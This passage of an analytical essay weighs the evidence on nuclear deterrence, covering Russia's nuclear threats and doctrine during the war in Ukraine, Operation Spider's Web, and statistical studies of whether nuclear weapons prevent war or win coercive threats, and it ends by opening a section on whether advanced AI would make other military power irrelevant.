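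*Averting Acute Escalation in Russia's War against Ukraine*, a study from Oxford, concluded that nuclear intimidation had some success in limiting Western aid, although governments resisted it. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, agreed about the Biden years but thought the threats had lost their force by October 2025. That month Ukraine was asking for Tomahawk cruise missiles. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, warned that Russia could not tell a nuclear Tomahawk from a conventional one in flight, according to Charter 97's *ISW* (2025). President Trump did not send the missiles that autumn, but he said the United States needed them, so it is unclear whether the warning had any effect.

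The evidence for claim 4, that nuclear weapons let a state get its way by threat, is therefore mixed. Russia's nuclear threats probably delayed some new kinds of aid, but there is no sign that they made any government withdraw aid it was already giving. Trump briefly suspended American aid in March 2025, but because of a quarrel with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

### The fears of autumn 2022

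Russia probably came closest to using a nuclear weapon in the autumn of 2022. In September a Ukrainian counter-offensive drove the Russian army out of most of Kharkiv province. On 21 September Putin ordered a mobilisation and said he would defend Russian territory by all available means and was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four more Ukrainian provinces part of Russia and said the United States had set a "precedent" by using nuclear weapons in the Second World War.

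Chyba cited press reports that American intelligence thought the probability of nuclear use might rise as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in the south collapsed. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later spoke of a "genuine risk". In October the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, confronted his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, by telephone. He told him, "We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons", which became the title of a later account of the crisis. Shoigu then told several Western ministers that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. The ministers suspected that Russia wanted a pretext.

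Most of Russia's other nuclear threats deserve less attention. Voice of America, a US government broadcaster, counted 135 threats between the invasion and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that most were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures that did not change the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. He made an exception for late September and early October 2022. Public and secret evidence from those weeks indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing the ground for a possible nuclear explosion to stop the Ukrainian advance.

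Some Ukrainians doubt that Russia's nuclear preparations are real. A Ukrainian general named Pavlenko told RBC-Ukraine that Russia stages them for Western intelligence to find, and even changes its doctrine to make a planted story more believable. Staged preparations could look much like real ones from outside. American officials said at the time that they had seen no sign of Russia moving warheads out of storage, which is consistent with either a bluff or a plan at an early stage.

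The Russian army did not collapse as American analysts had feared. In November it retreated from Kherson city across the Dnipro river with most of its troops intact. American officials had privately warned Moscow that using nuclear weapons would have catastrophic consequences, and China and India had made clear that they opposed nuclear use. Any of these may have helped keep Russia from using a nuclear weapon, as may the doubtful military value of a small one against a dispersed army. Without Russian records, nobody can say which was decisive, or whether Putin ever came close to ordering a nuclear strike.

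The threats did not protect the land Putin had just annexed. Ukraine retook the town of Lyman one day after the annexation ceremony and entered Kherson, the capital of one of the four annexed provinces, six weeks after it. Ukraine has kept fighting for all four, and in 2026 it recovered 277 square kilometres of northern Donetsk, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*. In November 2026 it destroyed a section of the bridge that joins Crimea to Russia. Putin responded by rejecting a ceasefire for energy sites and Black Sea shipping.

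### Kursk and the new doctrine

On 6 August 2024 the Ukrainian army invaded Kursk province, which is undisputed Russian territory. Within two weeks it claimed to control more than 1,000 square kilometres. No foreign army had occupied any of Russia since the Second World War. Zelensky wanted a buffer zone and prisoners to exchange, and he said the operation had shown Russia's red lines to be an illusion. Putin called the invasion a provocation and put the security service in charge of what he described as a counter-terrorist operation. It took Russia until the spring of 2025, with the help of more than 10,000 North Korean soldiers, to drive the Ukrainians out.

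Ukraine still held part of Kursk when Putin signed the new doctrine. The official English text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), and the version it replaced is available as CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020). Four points matter for this war:

| Situation | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
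| Conventional attack | Nuclear use possible if "the very existence of the state" is in jeopardy | Possible if there is a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Attack on important state or military sites | Possible if their loss could disrupt nuclear retaliation | Almost unchanged |
| Large air attack | Covers only ballistic missiles | Adds mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border |
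| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support | Not mentioned | Counts as a joint attack by both |

The occupation of Kursk never threatened Russia's existence, so it did not meet the 2020 condition for nuclear use. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the seizure of Kursk could meet the new condition, and that the doctrine leaves open whether the four annexed provinces count as Russian territory. Putin had lowered the published threshold to about the level of an attack that he was already fighting without nuclear weapons. Because the new condition requires a "critical" threat, he can still decide that an attack does not meet it.

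Minic (2025) explained the revision as part of an effort to repair Russian deterrence, which had assumed a weak and divided West and had worked badly in 2022. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) similarly interpreted the revision as a sign that Russia's conventional forces had weakened, and did not expect it to make nuclear use in Ukraine more likely. If so, Russia relied more on nuclear threats because its army had performed worse than expected, which counts against claim 3, that a nuclear-armed state does not need strong conventional forces.

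### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had spent 18 months smuggling drones and explosives into Russia and hiding them in wooden containers with roofs that opened by remote control. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), lorries carried 117 drones to places near five air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Pilots probably steered the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. Some drones lost the signal and used artificial intelligence to keep flying along planned routes. The attack on the base at Ukrainka failed because the explosives went off on the way.

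The SBU said that it had hit 41 aircraft, or 34 per cent of Russia's cruise missile carriers, a figure that Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* could not verify. Outside analysts arrived at lower numbers:

| Estimate | Destroyed | All aircraft hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | Unclear | 41 |
| Janes, from video and satellite images | 12 | 14, and possibly 8 more |
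| American officials | 10 or 11 | About 20 |
| The Insider, from open sources | 15 | Up to 23 |

The American figures come from bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*, and the last row from The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*. Ukraine's claim is hard to use because some reports give it as 41 aircraft destroyed and others as 41 damaged or merely attacked. Janes' count is probably the most reliable because it matched aircraft in the videos with wrecks in satellite images. Janes identified the wrecks of seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane.

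Russia replied with large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. Gottemoeller treated the raid as a defeat for Russian doctrine, because Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. The defeat looks smaller given the doctrine's wording, since both versions require an attack that could disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate, and this one was far too small to do that. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reports that the Federation of American Scientists had estimated that 52 Tu-95MS bombers were in service, so Russia lost about one in seven of them. Strategic bombers make up only about 10 per cent of Russia's deployed strategic delivery vehicles, according to *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, and Ukraine did not hit the missiles in silos and submarines. The new condition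 about mass air attacks did not clearly apply either, because the drones took off inside Russia and did not cross the border in flight.

Russia had also been using these bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, and Janes found footage of a drone flying beneath a cruise missile mounted under a bomber's wing. Ukraine therefore had an obvious conventional reason for the raid, which made it harder for Russia to present the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it. The same raid might have been much more dangerous against a state with a small arsenal, because a dozen aircraft could be a large share of that state's ability to retaliate.

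In November 2026 Medvedev wrote in an article that Ukraine and NATO had "formally" already created situations in which Russia, under its doctrine, considers a nuclear strike, but that Putin also weighs whether the response would be proportionate to the damage, according to TASS's *Kiev, NATO brought Russia to nuclear threshold, but Moscow weighs all factors*. He also admitted that the war had not so far made nuclear use a direct necessity, according to Yeni Safak's *Medvedev says Russia has right, in some cases ‘obligation’*. A week earlier, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had signed a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). The Institute for the Study of War regarded Medvedev's article as another attempt to frighten Western governments, and observed that several years of Ukrainian strikes and ground operations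 in Russia had not made nuclear use more likely.

Ukraine's raids, bombing and eight-month occupation of Russian territory are among the clearest counterexamples to Claim 2, that nobody attacks a nuclear-armed state. The weaker version, that nobody tries to conquer such a state or overthrow its government, still holds, because Ukraine has never tried to do either to Russia. But as in 1973, the war is not much of a test of that version, because Ukraine does not have an army that could reach Moscow.

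### Have NATO's arsenals protected the supply lines?

Russia has not openly attacked Western weapons shipments in Poland or Romania, but it has tried less direct methods. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. That November an explosion damaged a Polish railway line that carries supplies towards Ukraine, and the Polish government blamed Russian intelligence. Sabotage lets a government do things it would not do openly, as the Soviet Union did when its pilots fought secretly in Korea.

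Chyba thought Russia's restraint had too many possible causes to be credited to nuclear weapons alone. An open attack would bring in NATO, which has much stronger conventional forces, and the Russian army is already fully occupied in Ukraine. NATO's nuclear guarantee also seems to work without matching Russia's arsenal of shorter-range weapons. Russia has more than a thousand of these, while NATO has perhaps 200 nuclear bombs for its aircraft, along with several hundred cruise missiles and a few small submarine warheads.

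Finland and Sweden sent weapons to Ukraine from the first weeks of the war but joined NATO only in April 2023 and March 2024. Russia did not bomb them in the meantime, although no alliance was yet bound to defend them. This suggests that Russia had reasons other than NATO's nuclear guarantee for leaving suppliers alone. The comparison with NATO suppliers is weak because Britain promised both countries help in May 2022, and because they were less important as supply routes than Poland.

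### Did a nuclear shield make the invasion possible?

Some scholars see the war as proof that nuclear weapons help a state conquer its neighbours. Mark Bell, whom Chyba quoted, wrote that they "act as a shield behind which Russia can engage in aggression". This is a version of the stability-instability paradox, closer to Kapur's account of Pakistan than to Snyder's original argument. Russia is conventionally weaker than NATO and relies on NATO's fear of nuclear war to keep the alliance out. But the victim is a third country without nuclear weapons, a case that neither Snyder nor Kapur mainly had in mind.

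Bailo and Goldsmith rejected this reading in *Ignore the Paradox*, written for E-International Relations a few months into the war. They argued that statistical studies had found little support for the paradox and that only the Kargil war fitted it, though specialists disagreed about even that case. They also thought the theory too vague to guide policy. Andrew Kydd had used it to argue that the war would probably not spread, because under the theory the West could arm Ukraine as long as NATO did not fight Russia directly, while Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson had used it to argue that a wider conventional war was becoming more likely. Bailo and Goldsmith objected that the theory gave no reason to set the limit at direct fighting, as Kydd did, since India and Pakistan had fought each other directly at Kargil.

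They explained the war with two more ordinary ideas. Mutual assured destruction makes both sides careful about anything that could lead to nuclear war, and a conventionally weaker state is careful about fighting a stronger one. They thought Russia's behavior fit these ideas, since it avoided conflict with NATO even while its campaign was failing. They therefore recommended putting more conventional pressure on Russia while leaving Putin a way out.

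Bailo and Goldsmith disagree with Bell less than it seems. They accept that nuclear weapons make NATO cautious, which is what Bell means by a shield, but they dispute that Russia invaded because it felt protected. NATO later followed something like their advice, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But they also wrote that Russia had consistently signalled that it would consider nuclear use only if its existence were threatened. The evidence about autumn 2022 and Russia's 2024 doctrine make that assumption seem too optimistic.

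The invasion alone does not settle the question, since states without nuclear weapons have also invaded their neighbours. Russian records from the winter of 2021-22 would be the best evidence. If Putin's advisers considered Western intervention and dismissed it because of the Russian arsenal, that would support Bell. If they expected to win before anyone could react, or thought the West too weak to act, the arsenal would matter much less. The public evidence is mixed. Russia expected a quick victory, and Biden had already said he would not send troops. But on the morning of the invasion Putin also threatened anyone who interfered with consequences they had never seen in their history, so he evidently thought the nuclear threat useful.

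The timing of Russia's wars is some evidence against a purely nuclear explanation. Russia had a secure arsenal for decades before it attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, so something else must explain why it attacked when it did. Each attack could still have depended on the arsenal to deter NATO from intervening. Testing this would require knowing how NATO would have treated an equally strong aggressor without nuclear weapons, and the closest available case is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

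Russia's behaviour after a ceasefire may be more informative. Chyba pointed to Narva, an Estonian city on the Russian border where 88 per cent of residents are ethnic Russians, and which Putin has described as historically Russian. If Russia seized Narva while its army was still weaker than NATO's, counting on fear of nuclear war to prevent a counter-attack, that would be strong evidence for the shield argument. Continued restraint would be weaker evidence for Bailo and Goldsmith's view, because NATO's own nuclear weapons could explain it just as well.

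## What do statistical studies find about nuclear weapons, war and threats?

Kargil, Kursk and Iran's missile attacks each had their own causes, so no single case can show what nuclear weapons changed. Political scientists have tried to address this by comparing thousands of pairs of states, with and without nuclear weapons, over several decades. They still disagree, mostly about which pairs to compare.

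### How the studies count

Most of these studies compare pairs of states, called dyads, year by year. The United States and the Soviet Union in 1962 are one dyad-year, and Tanzania and Turkey in 1962 are another. For each dyad-year, researchers note whether the two states had a militarized interstate dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force, which can be anything from a warning to a full war. The records usually come from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic collection of data on conflict. A dispute normally counts as a war if at least 1,000 people die in battle, so Kargil is classed as a war but Galwan is not.

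The researchers then use a regression to estimate how the chance of a dispute or war between two states varies with whether both, one or neither has nuclear weapons, while accounting for other influences such as distance, alliances and military strength.

Pairs of nuclear-armed states are a tiny part of the data. Bailo and Goldsmith assembled 566,221 dyad-years for 1954 to 2010, and both states had nuclear weapons in 1,115 of them, or 0.2 per cent, drawn from 44 pairs. The nine current nuclear powers make 36 pairs, and the other eight presumably involve South Africa, which built a few bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Twenty-five of the 44 pairs had no conflict.

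Such small numbers make claim 1, that nuclear-armed states do not fight each other, hard to test. Suppose ordinary pairs of states go to war once in every 10,000 dyad-years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, the expected number of wars in 1,115 dyad-years would be only about 0.1, and the chance of seeing none would be nearly 90 per cent. The absence of wars would then be almost no evidence for the claim.

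The comparison looks different if it covers only serious rivals. The five nuclear pairs with the most conflict in Bailo and Goldsmith's data account for 193 dyad-years. If such rivals would otherwise fight a war every 50 years, they should have fought about four wars in that time. They fought one, Kargil, and the chance of one or none would be about 10 per cent. This is weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war, and it depends heavily on the guess of one war every 50 years.

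Cause and effect are also hard to separate because states do not acquire nuclear weapons at random. India and Pakistan built theirs partly because they had already fought each other, so a researcher who ignored that history could attribute conflict to the weapons when it came from the existing rivalry.

### Wars between nuclear-armed states

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Robert Rauchhaus (2009) compared all pairs of states in the international system. When only one state had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were more likely. When both had them, war was much less likely, but they took more risks in less intense disputes. Rauchhaus saw this as support for the stability-instability paradox.

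Bell and Miller (2015) challenged these results in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They reproduced the analysis with Rauchhaus's own data and code, but one estimate was hard to believe because it implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.

Bell and Miller attributed this figure to a computational error. The most likely error is what statisticians call separation. Regressions of this kind work with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If the nuclear pairs in a dataset fought no wars, their odds of war are zero, and the best-fitting estimate is that they are infinitely less likely to fight than other pairs. A computer cannot reach infinity, so it stops at a very large number that depends on the software and does not measure how much less likely these pairs were to fight. An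 estimate of 2.7 million corresponds to a regression coefficient of about −14.8, because e^14.8 is about 2.7 million.

One common correction for separation amounts, in a simple table, to adding half an observation to every cell. Suppose a dataset has 50 wars in 500,000 dyad-years among pairs without nuclear weapons, and none in 1,115 dyad-years among nuclear pairs. After the correction, the estimated odds of war are about 4.4 times higher for nuclear pairs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 72. Data like these are compatible with nuclear weapons preventing most wars, but also with their making war many times more likely.

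Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than non-nuclear pairs. However, the data are too thin to rule out a large effect. Bell and Miller accepted that nuclear weapons might still deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest, which would fit the weaker version of claim 1. They also pointed out that nuclear powers have other reasons not to fight each other, since conventional war between great powers is very destructive and most nuclear powers are not neighbours.

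Bell and Miller disagreed with Rauchhaus about small conflicts too. When they accounted for how often two states had fought before both had nuclear weapons, they found no significant increase in low-level fighting afterwards. Some of the later clashes between India and Pakistan, for example, would probably have happened even without nuclear weapons.

### Bolder, or safer?

There is much more evidence about pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons. By one widely used count, nuclear-armed states fought sixteen wars with non-nuclear states between 1945 and 2010 and had hundreds of smaller disputes with them.

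Bell and Miller found that these mixed pairs had more low-level conflict than non-nuclear pairs, though not more wars. They thought the most likely explanation was that a state's interests expand once it has nuclear weapons, so it gets into disputes with states it has never fought. They found no sign that states regularly use nuclear weapons as a shield for attacking stronger opponents that had previously deterred them. If the same pattern held for Iran, a nuclear-armed Iran might start disputes with new opponents in the region but would not become more aggressive towards Israel or its other old enemies.

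Mark Bell has also described Russia's arsenal as a shield for its aggression in Ukraine. This is consistent with the finding, because Ukraine was weaker than Russia and the shield was against intervention by NATO. A study that counts disputes between pairs of states is poorly suited to detecting an arsenal's effect on a third party.

Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, showed that Bell and Miller's result depended heavily on their choices to include every pair of states and to pool all the observations in one regression. Pooling treats a difference between two pairs much like a change within one pair. For example, the United States has had many more disputes than Bolivia, and probably would have even without nuclear weapons. A pooled regression can attribute this difference to the weapons unless its other variables capture whatever else makes the United States unusual.

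When Suh used methods that allow for such differences, the emboldening effect became much less reliable. A deterrent effect held up better, with other states less likely to target nuclear-armed states in militarized disputes. This is some of the best statistical evidence for a modest form of claim 2, that nuclear weapons make attacks on their owners rarer.

*Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), an earlier study of all international crises from 1945 to 2000, similarly found that the opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained about turning to violence. It also found that nuclear weapons made little difference to how often crises happened. This need not conflict with Suh's result, because militarized disputes include many minor threats that never become crises. Beardsley and Asal also found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises,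 and Iran's recent wars fit that pattern.

### Does a stable balance lead to more fighting?

Snyder's version of the paradox is about how secure nuclear arsenals are, but Rauchhaus (and, separately, Bell and Miller) measured only whether states had them. In an unpublished draft, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) tried to test stability directly. They used the 46 militarized disputes between nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992 and recorded which missiles and bombers could reach which countries.

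They called a pair of states stable if each could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. A state passed this test if its missiles or bombers could cover the distance between the two capitals, or if it had missiles on submarines. A dispute was more than ten times as likely under a stable balance as under an unstable one, an increase of 950 per cent. They also tried measures that accounted for the size of the arsenals. A state with more than 75 per cent of a pair's warheads, for instance, could aim at least three at each of its opponent's and might hope to destroy them in a first strike.

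This is the strongest statistical result in favour of Snyder, but the main measure is crude. A state whose few bombers could reach the enemy's capital would meet it even if a surprise attack could easily destroy them all. Distance could also explain part of the result, because neighbours come within range of each other sooner and have more to quarrel about. Kroenig and Trager controlled for other influences, but there are so few nuclear pairs that it is hard to be sure the controls removed this problem. They also acknowledged that some models predict the opposite, as Kapur's account of Pakistan does.

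### Why the averages mislead

Bailo and Goldsmith gave every pair a conflict score for each year. It is 0 if the two states had no dispute, and it rises with the level of force they used and the number of people they lost in battle, to a maximum of 6 or 7. Nuclear pairs seem much more violent than the rest:

| Nuclear weapons in the pair | Pairs | Dyad-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
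| Both states | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| One state | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Neither state | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |

Most pairs of countries without nuclear weapons have little contact and nothing to fight about, which makes the non-nuclear world look unusually peaceful. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that nuclear weapons made conflict 25 times worse. Bailo and Goldsmith asked whether anyone should make a prediction for a nuclear-armed Botswana and Costa Rica, a pair that counts as much as India and Pakistan in a study that pools every pair.

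The average for nuclear pairs is also misleading, because five rivalries account for about 85 per cent of the conflict among them. This share comes from multiplying each pair's average score by its number of years. India and Pakistan have the highest average, 3.54. The next four pairs are the United States with China, Russia and Pakistan, and Russia with China. The other 39 pairs average about 0.04, the same as pairs with one nuclear-armed state. They include allies such as Britain and France, which nobody would expect to fight even without nuclear weapons.

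### Building an artificial pair

Bailo and Goldsmith wanted to know how much conflict a particular pair would have had if it had not gone nuclear. No real pair resembles a non-nuclear India and Pakistan closely enough, so they built artificial ones by a method called synthetic control. Economists had used it to estimate how much conflict had cost the Basque Country. It works in four steps:

1. Choose the year in which both states had a plausible nuclear deterrent. For India and Pakistan, Bailo and Goldsmith chose 1990 instead of 1998, the year of the tests.
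2. Collect a "donor pool" of other pairs with a similar record of conflict before that year. Their pools had 17 to 27 pairs. They left out any pair in which both states had nuclear weapons and any that included one of the two states under study.
3. Give each donor a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted mixture resembles the real pair as closely as possible before the chosen year. They matched the pairs on past conflict and on 21 predictors, including distance, trade, alliances and relative military strength.
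4. Use the same weights after the chosen year, and compare the mixture with what really happened.

The estimated effect of going nuclear is Y − Σ wⱼYⱼ, where Y is the real pair's conflict score in some later year, and wⱼ and Yⱼ are donor j's weight and score. In the artificial India-Pakistan pair, the Egypt-Israel pair has a weight of 0.565 and the Greece-Turkey pair 0.324. If Egypt and Israel scored 1 in one year, Greece and Turkey 2 and the remaining donors 0, the artificial pair would score about 1.2. If India and Pakistan really scored 4 that year, the estimated effect would be about 2.8.

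Only three nuclear rivalries had enough earlier data for this method:

| Pair and year | Main donors, with weights | Typical error before that year | Conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| India-Pakistan, 1990 | Egypt-Israel 0.565, Greece-Turkey 0.324, Nicaragua-Costa Rica 0.106 | 0.64 | Well above the artificial pair |
| China-India, 1988 | Nicaragua-Costa Rica 0.531, Greece-Turkey 0.347, Honduras-El Salvador 0.122 | 1.03 | About the same, near zero |
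| North Korea-United States, 2006 | Israel-Saudi Arabia 0.354, Greece-Turkey 0.285, Yugoslavia-Turkey and China-Thailand about 0.175 each | 1.20 | Below the artificial pair |

Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested a narrower version, based on Powell's model, in which nuclear weapons encourage conflict when the weaker state cares more about the dispute. This condition applied to Pakistan, which on average had less than 20 per cent of India's military capabilities, and to North Korea, which had less than 5 per cent of America's. The narrower version did not predict more conflict between China and India, because both seemed to care little about their border. The prediction again held for India and Pakistan but not for North Korea.

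Even the result for India and Pakistan is open to doubt. Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979, make up more than half of the artificial pair. Ganguly offered the Kashmir uprising and the end of the Soviet war in Afghanistan as alternative explanations. No donor pair experienced anything like either event, so synthetic control cannot separate their effects from those of the weapons.

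The conflict score also doesn't distinguish large wars by size. It puts every conflict with at least 1,000 deaths in the same top category, so Kargil ranks with the far bloodier war of 1971. Bailo and Goldsmith also averaged the scores over five years, which put Kargil above the wars of 1965 and 1971 because the years before it were more violent. Their result therefore means that India and Pakistan fought more persistently after 1990. It does not contradict the view that nuclear weapons prevented another war like the one in 1971, and the paradox predicts this combination of fewer large wars and more small clashes.

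The two negative results are no stronger. The conflict score for China and India was already close to zero, its minimum, so the study could hardly have detected a calming effect. The data also end in 2010, before the deaths at Galwan. For North Korea and the United States, the study had only four years of data after 2006. In the last of those years, 46 sailors died when the South Korean warship *Cheonan* was sunk, almost certainly by a North Korean submarine. The score for this pair excluded those deaths because the sailors were not American.

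Three more rivalries lacked enough earlier data, so Bailo and Goldsmith could only look at the trends. Soviet-American and Chinese-American conflict did not rise sharply when the second state acquired nuclear weapons. Chinese-Soviet conflict did rise after China's first test in 1964, but it had fallen back after two decades. Their evidence is too limited to refute the paradox, but it is a good reason not to treat the paradox as established, as some of the researchers they criticised had done.

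### Fighting through others

*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) offered a new explanation for the mixed results. Earlier researchers had counted direct clashes and overlooked indirect ones, in which a state harms its rival without openly fighting it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's podcast about the study, *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, gives proxy wars, training for foreign forces, covert action and cyber operations as examples. After adding a measure of indirect conflict, Atwell and Logan found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it.

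This fits the narrow version of claim 1, that nuclear powers avoid direct combat over high stakes but still quarrel. It would also explain a lot that the militarized dispute records miss. Those records contain little of what NATO has done for Ukraine or the Soviet Union did for North Vietnam, because the opposing nuclear powers were not openly fighting each other.

But the finding has the same weakness as the older ones. The pairs with nuclear weapons include the superpowers, which had the money, allies and ambitions to take sides in wars all over the world. Without nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union might still have fought through proxies, or they might have fought each other directly. The weapons deterred a direct war only if the two countries would otherwise have fought one, and the finding doesn't show whether they would have.

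### Do nuclear threats get results?

Claim 4, that nuclear weapons let a state get its way by making threats, is more sharply disputed. In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two articles on it that seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argued that nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence, and repeated their two reasons in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013). First, nuclear weapons are not useful for taking territory, so a state that refuses a demand need not worry that the other side will use them to seize what it wants. Second, nuclear threats are hard to believe, because most disputes are not worth a nuclear war.

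They tested this with Sechser's dataset of more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, each a demand that another state change something, backed by a threat of force. Nuclear-armed states got what they wanted about 20 per cent of the time and other states about 32 per cent. In their regressions, threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states, but a show of force during the crisis made success more likely.

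In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) compared nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the one with more warheads tended to win. In brinkmanship, the side willing to run more risk wins, and a state with a larger arsenal can accept more risk because it would expect to suffer less in a nuclear war. If winning a crisis is worth 1 and backing down is worth 0, a state that would lose 10 in a nuclear war should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If a larger arsenal reduced its loss to 5, it could accept a risk of up to 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent.

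| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | More than 200 compellent threats, 1918-2001 | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, 1946-2001 |
| Comparison | States with and without nuclear weapons | Larger and smaller nuclear arsenals |
| Success | The target gives in to a demand | A state wins the crisis, whether or not it made a demand |
| Raw success rates | About 20% with nuclear weapons, 32% without | About 54% with the larger arsenal, 15% with the smaller |

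The two results could both be true, because nuclear weapons might be of little use in making demands while a larger arsenal still helped in a crisis. But some of Kroenig's cases involved no compellence. In the Congo in 1964, the United States helped fly in Belgian paratroopers, who rescued hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. The Soviet Union complained, and Kroenig counted the episode as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the United States had made no demand of the Soviet Union and received no concession from it.

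They also objected to how Kroenig had turned 20 crises into 52 observations. He divided the crises into 26 pairs of opponents and counted each pair twice, once for each side. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's reading, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 despite having fewer warheads, which would count against the theory. But Kroenig also paired the Soviet Union with Britain and with France, which had far smaller arsenals, and this added four observations in which the larger arsenal won. Britain and France were under American protection, and when Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the advantage of a larger arsenal disappeared.

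Kroenig (2013) was just as dismissive of their work, in a debate on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. In 10 of the 29 models in their online appendix, a state with nuclear weapons was significantly less likely to succeed with a threat. In some models, conventional weakness also appeared to be an advantage. Kroenig thought such "bizarre" results meant something was wrong with the dataset. He also complained that they had ignored half a century of work on how states can make nuclear threats believable, including Schelling's.

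Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are surprising. Weak states often have good reasons to defy strong ones, such as a reputation to build or voters to impress. Kroenig's own study had found that conventional strength and the stakes did not predict who won. As for Schelling, they said scholars had suggested ways to make nuclear threats credible but had not shown that these methods work in practice.

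Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset is better for testing claim 4, because every case includes a threat and a demand. But it counts all military threats by nuclear-armed states, most of which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so it tests the value of owning an arsenal more than the value of nuclear threats. It also leaves out governments that gave way before anyone threatened them. If nuclear-armed states get many such concessions, their explicit threats will mostly be against governments that are harder to coerce. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this selection and got the same result, but no correction can recover unrecorded concessions.

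*Survivability not Superiority*, a draft paper from Harvard by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), found that a coding mistake had made Kroenig's result look more certain than it was. Kroenig had meant to adjust for the links between observations from the same pair of countries, but a wrongly coded variable sorted them into 17 groups instead of 26. The original p-value, the probability of finding so strong a relationship if warhead numbers made no difference, was 0.003. Correcting the mistake raised it to 0.04, and a better adjustment for small samples raised it to 0.07, just above the usual limit of 0.05 for statistical significance.

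Higgins and colleagues also questioned the cases. France had no usable nuclear weapons in 1961, and Israel may have had none during the war of June 1967. Estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals around 2000 were so uncertain that nobody could confidently say which was larger. Leaving out only Britain and France made the advantage of a larger arsenal statistically insignificant.

They found a more consistent relationship between winning and having an assured second-strike capability, though they warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises. If the relationship is real, a state gains something in a crisis from an arsenal that would survive an attack, but not much from having more warheads than its opponent. Kroenig maintained the original claim in a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, where he again used 52 observations and estimated that states with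 larger arsenals were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

More elaborate statistics are unlikely to settle this question, because the crises differ too much. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises follow several different logics, which would explain why researchers have found no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one depending on which cases they chose and how they coded them. Kroenig's 20 cases include both the Cuban crisis and the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, and it is unclear what an average of the two would mean.

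The dispute still affects policy because some American strategists want more warheads to gain leverage over China and Russia. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in the Stimson Center paper *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argued that supporters of superiority confuse deterrence with compellence and expect weapons that prevent attacks to also win political concessions. Kroenig's data cannot refute that objection, because a state could count as a winner merely by keeping what it already had.

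## Would advanced AI make other military power irrelevant?

Some people have hoped that more warheads would win political concessions, and some now have a similar hope for artificial intelligence (AI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

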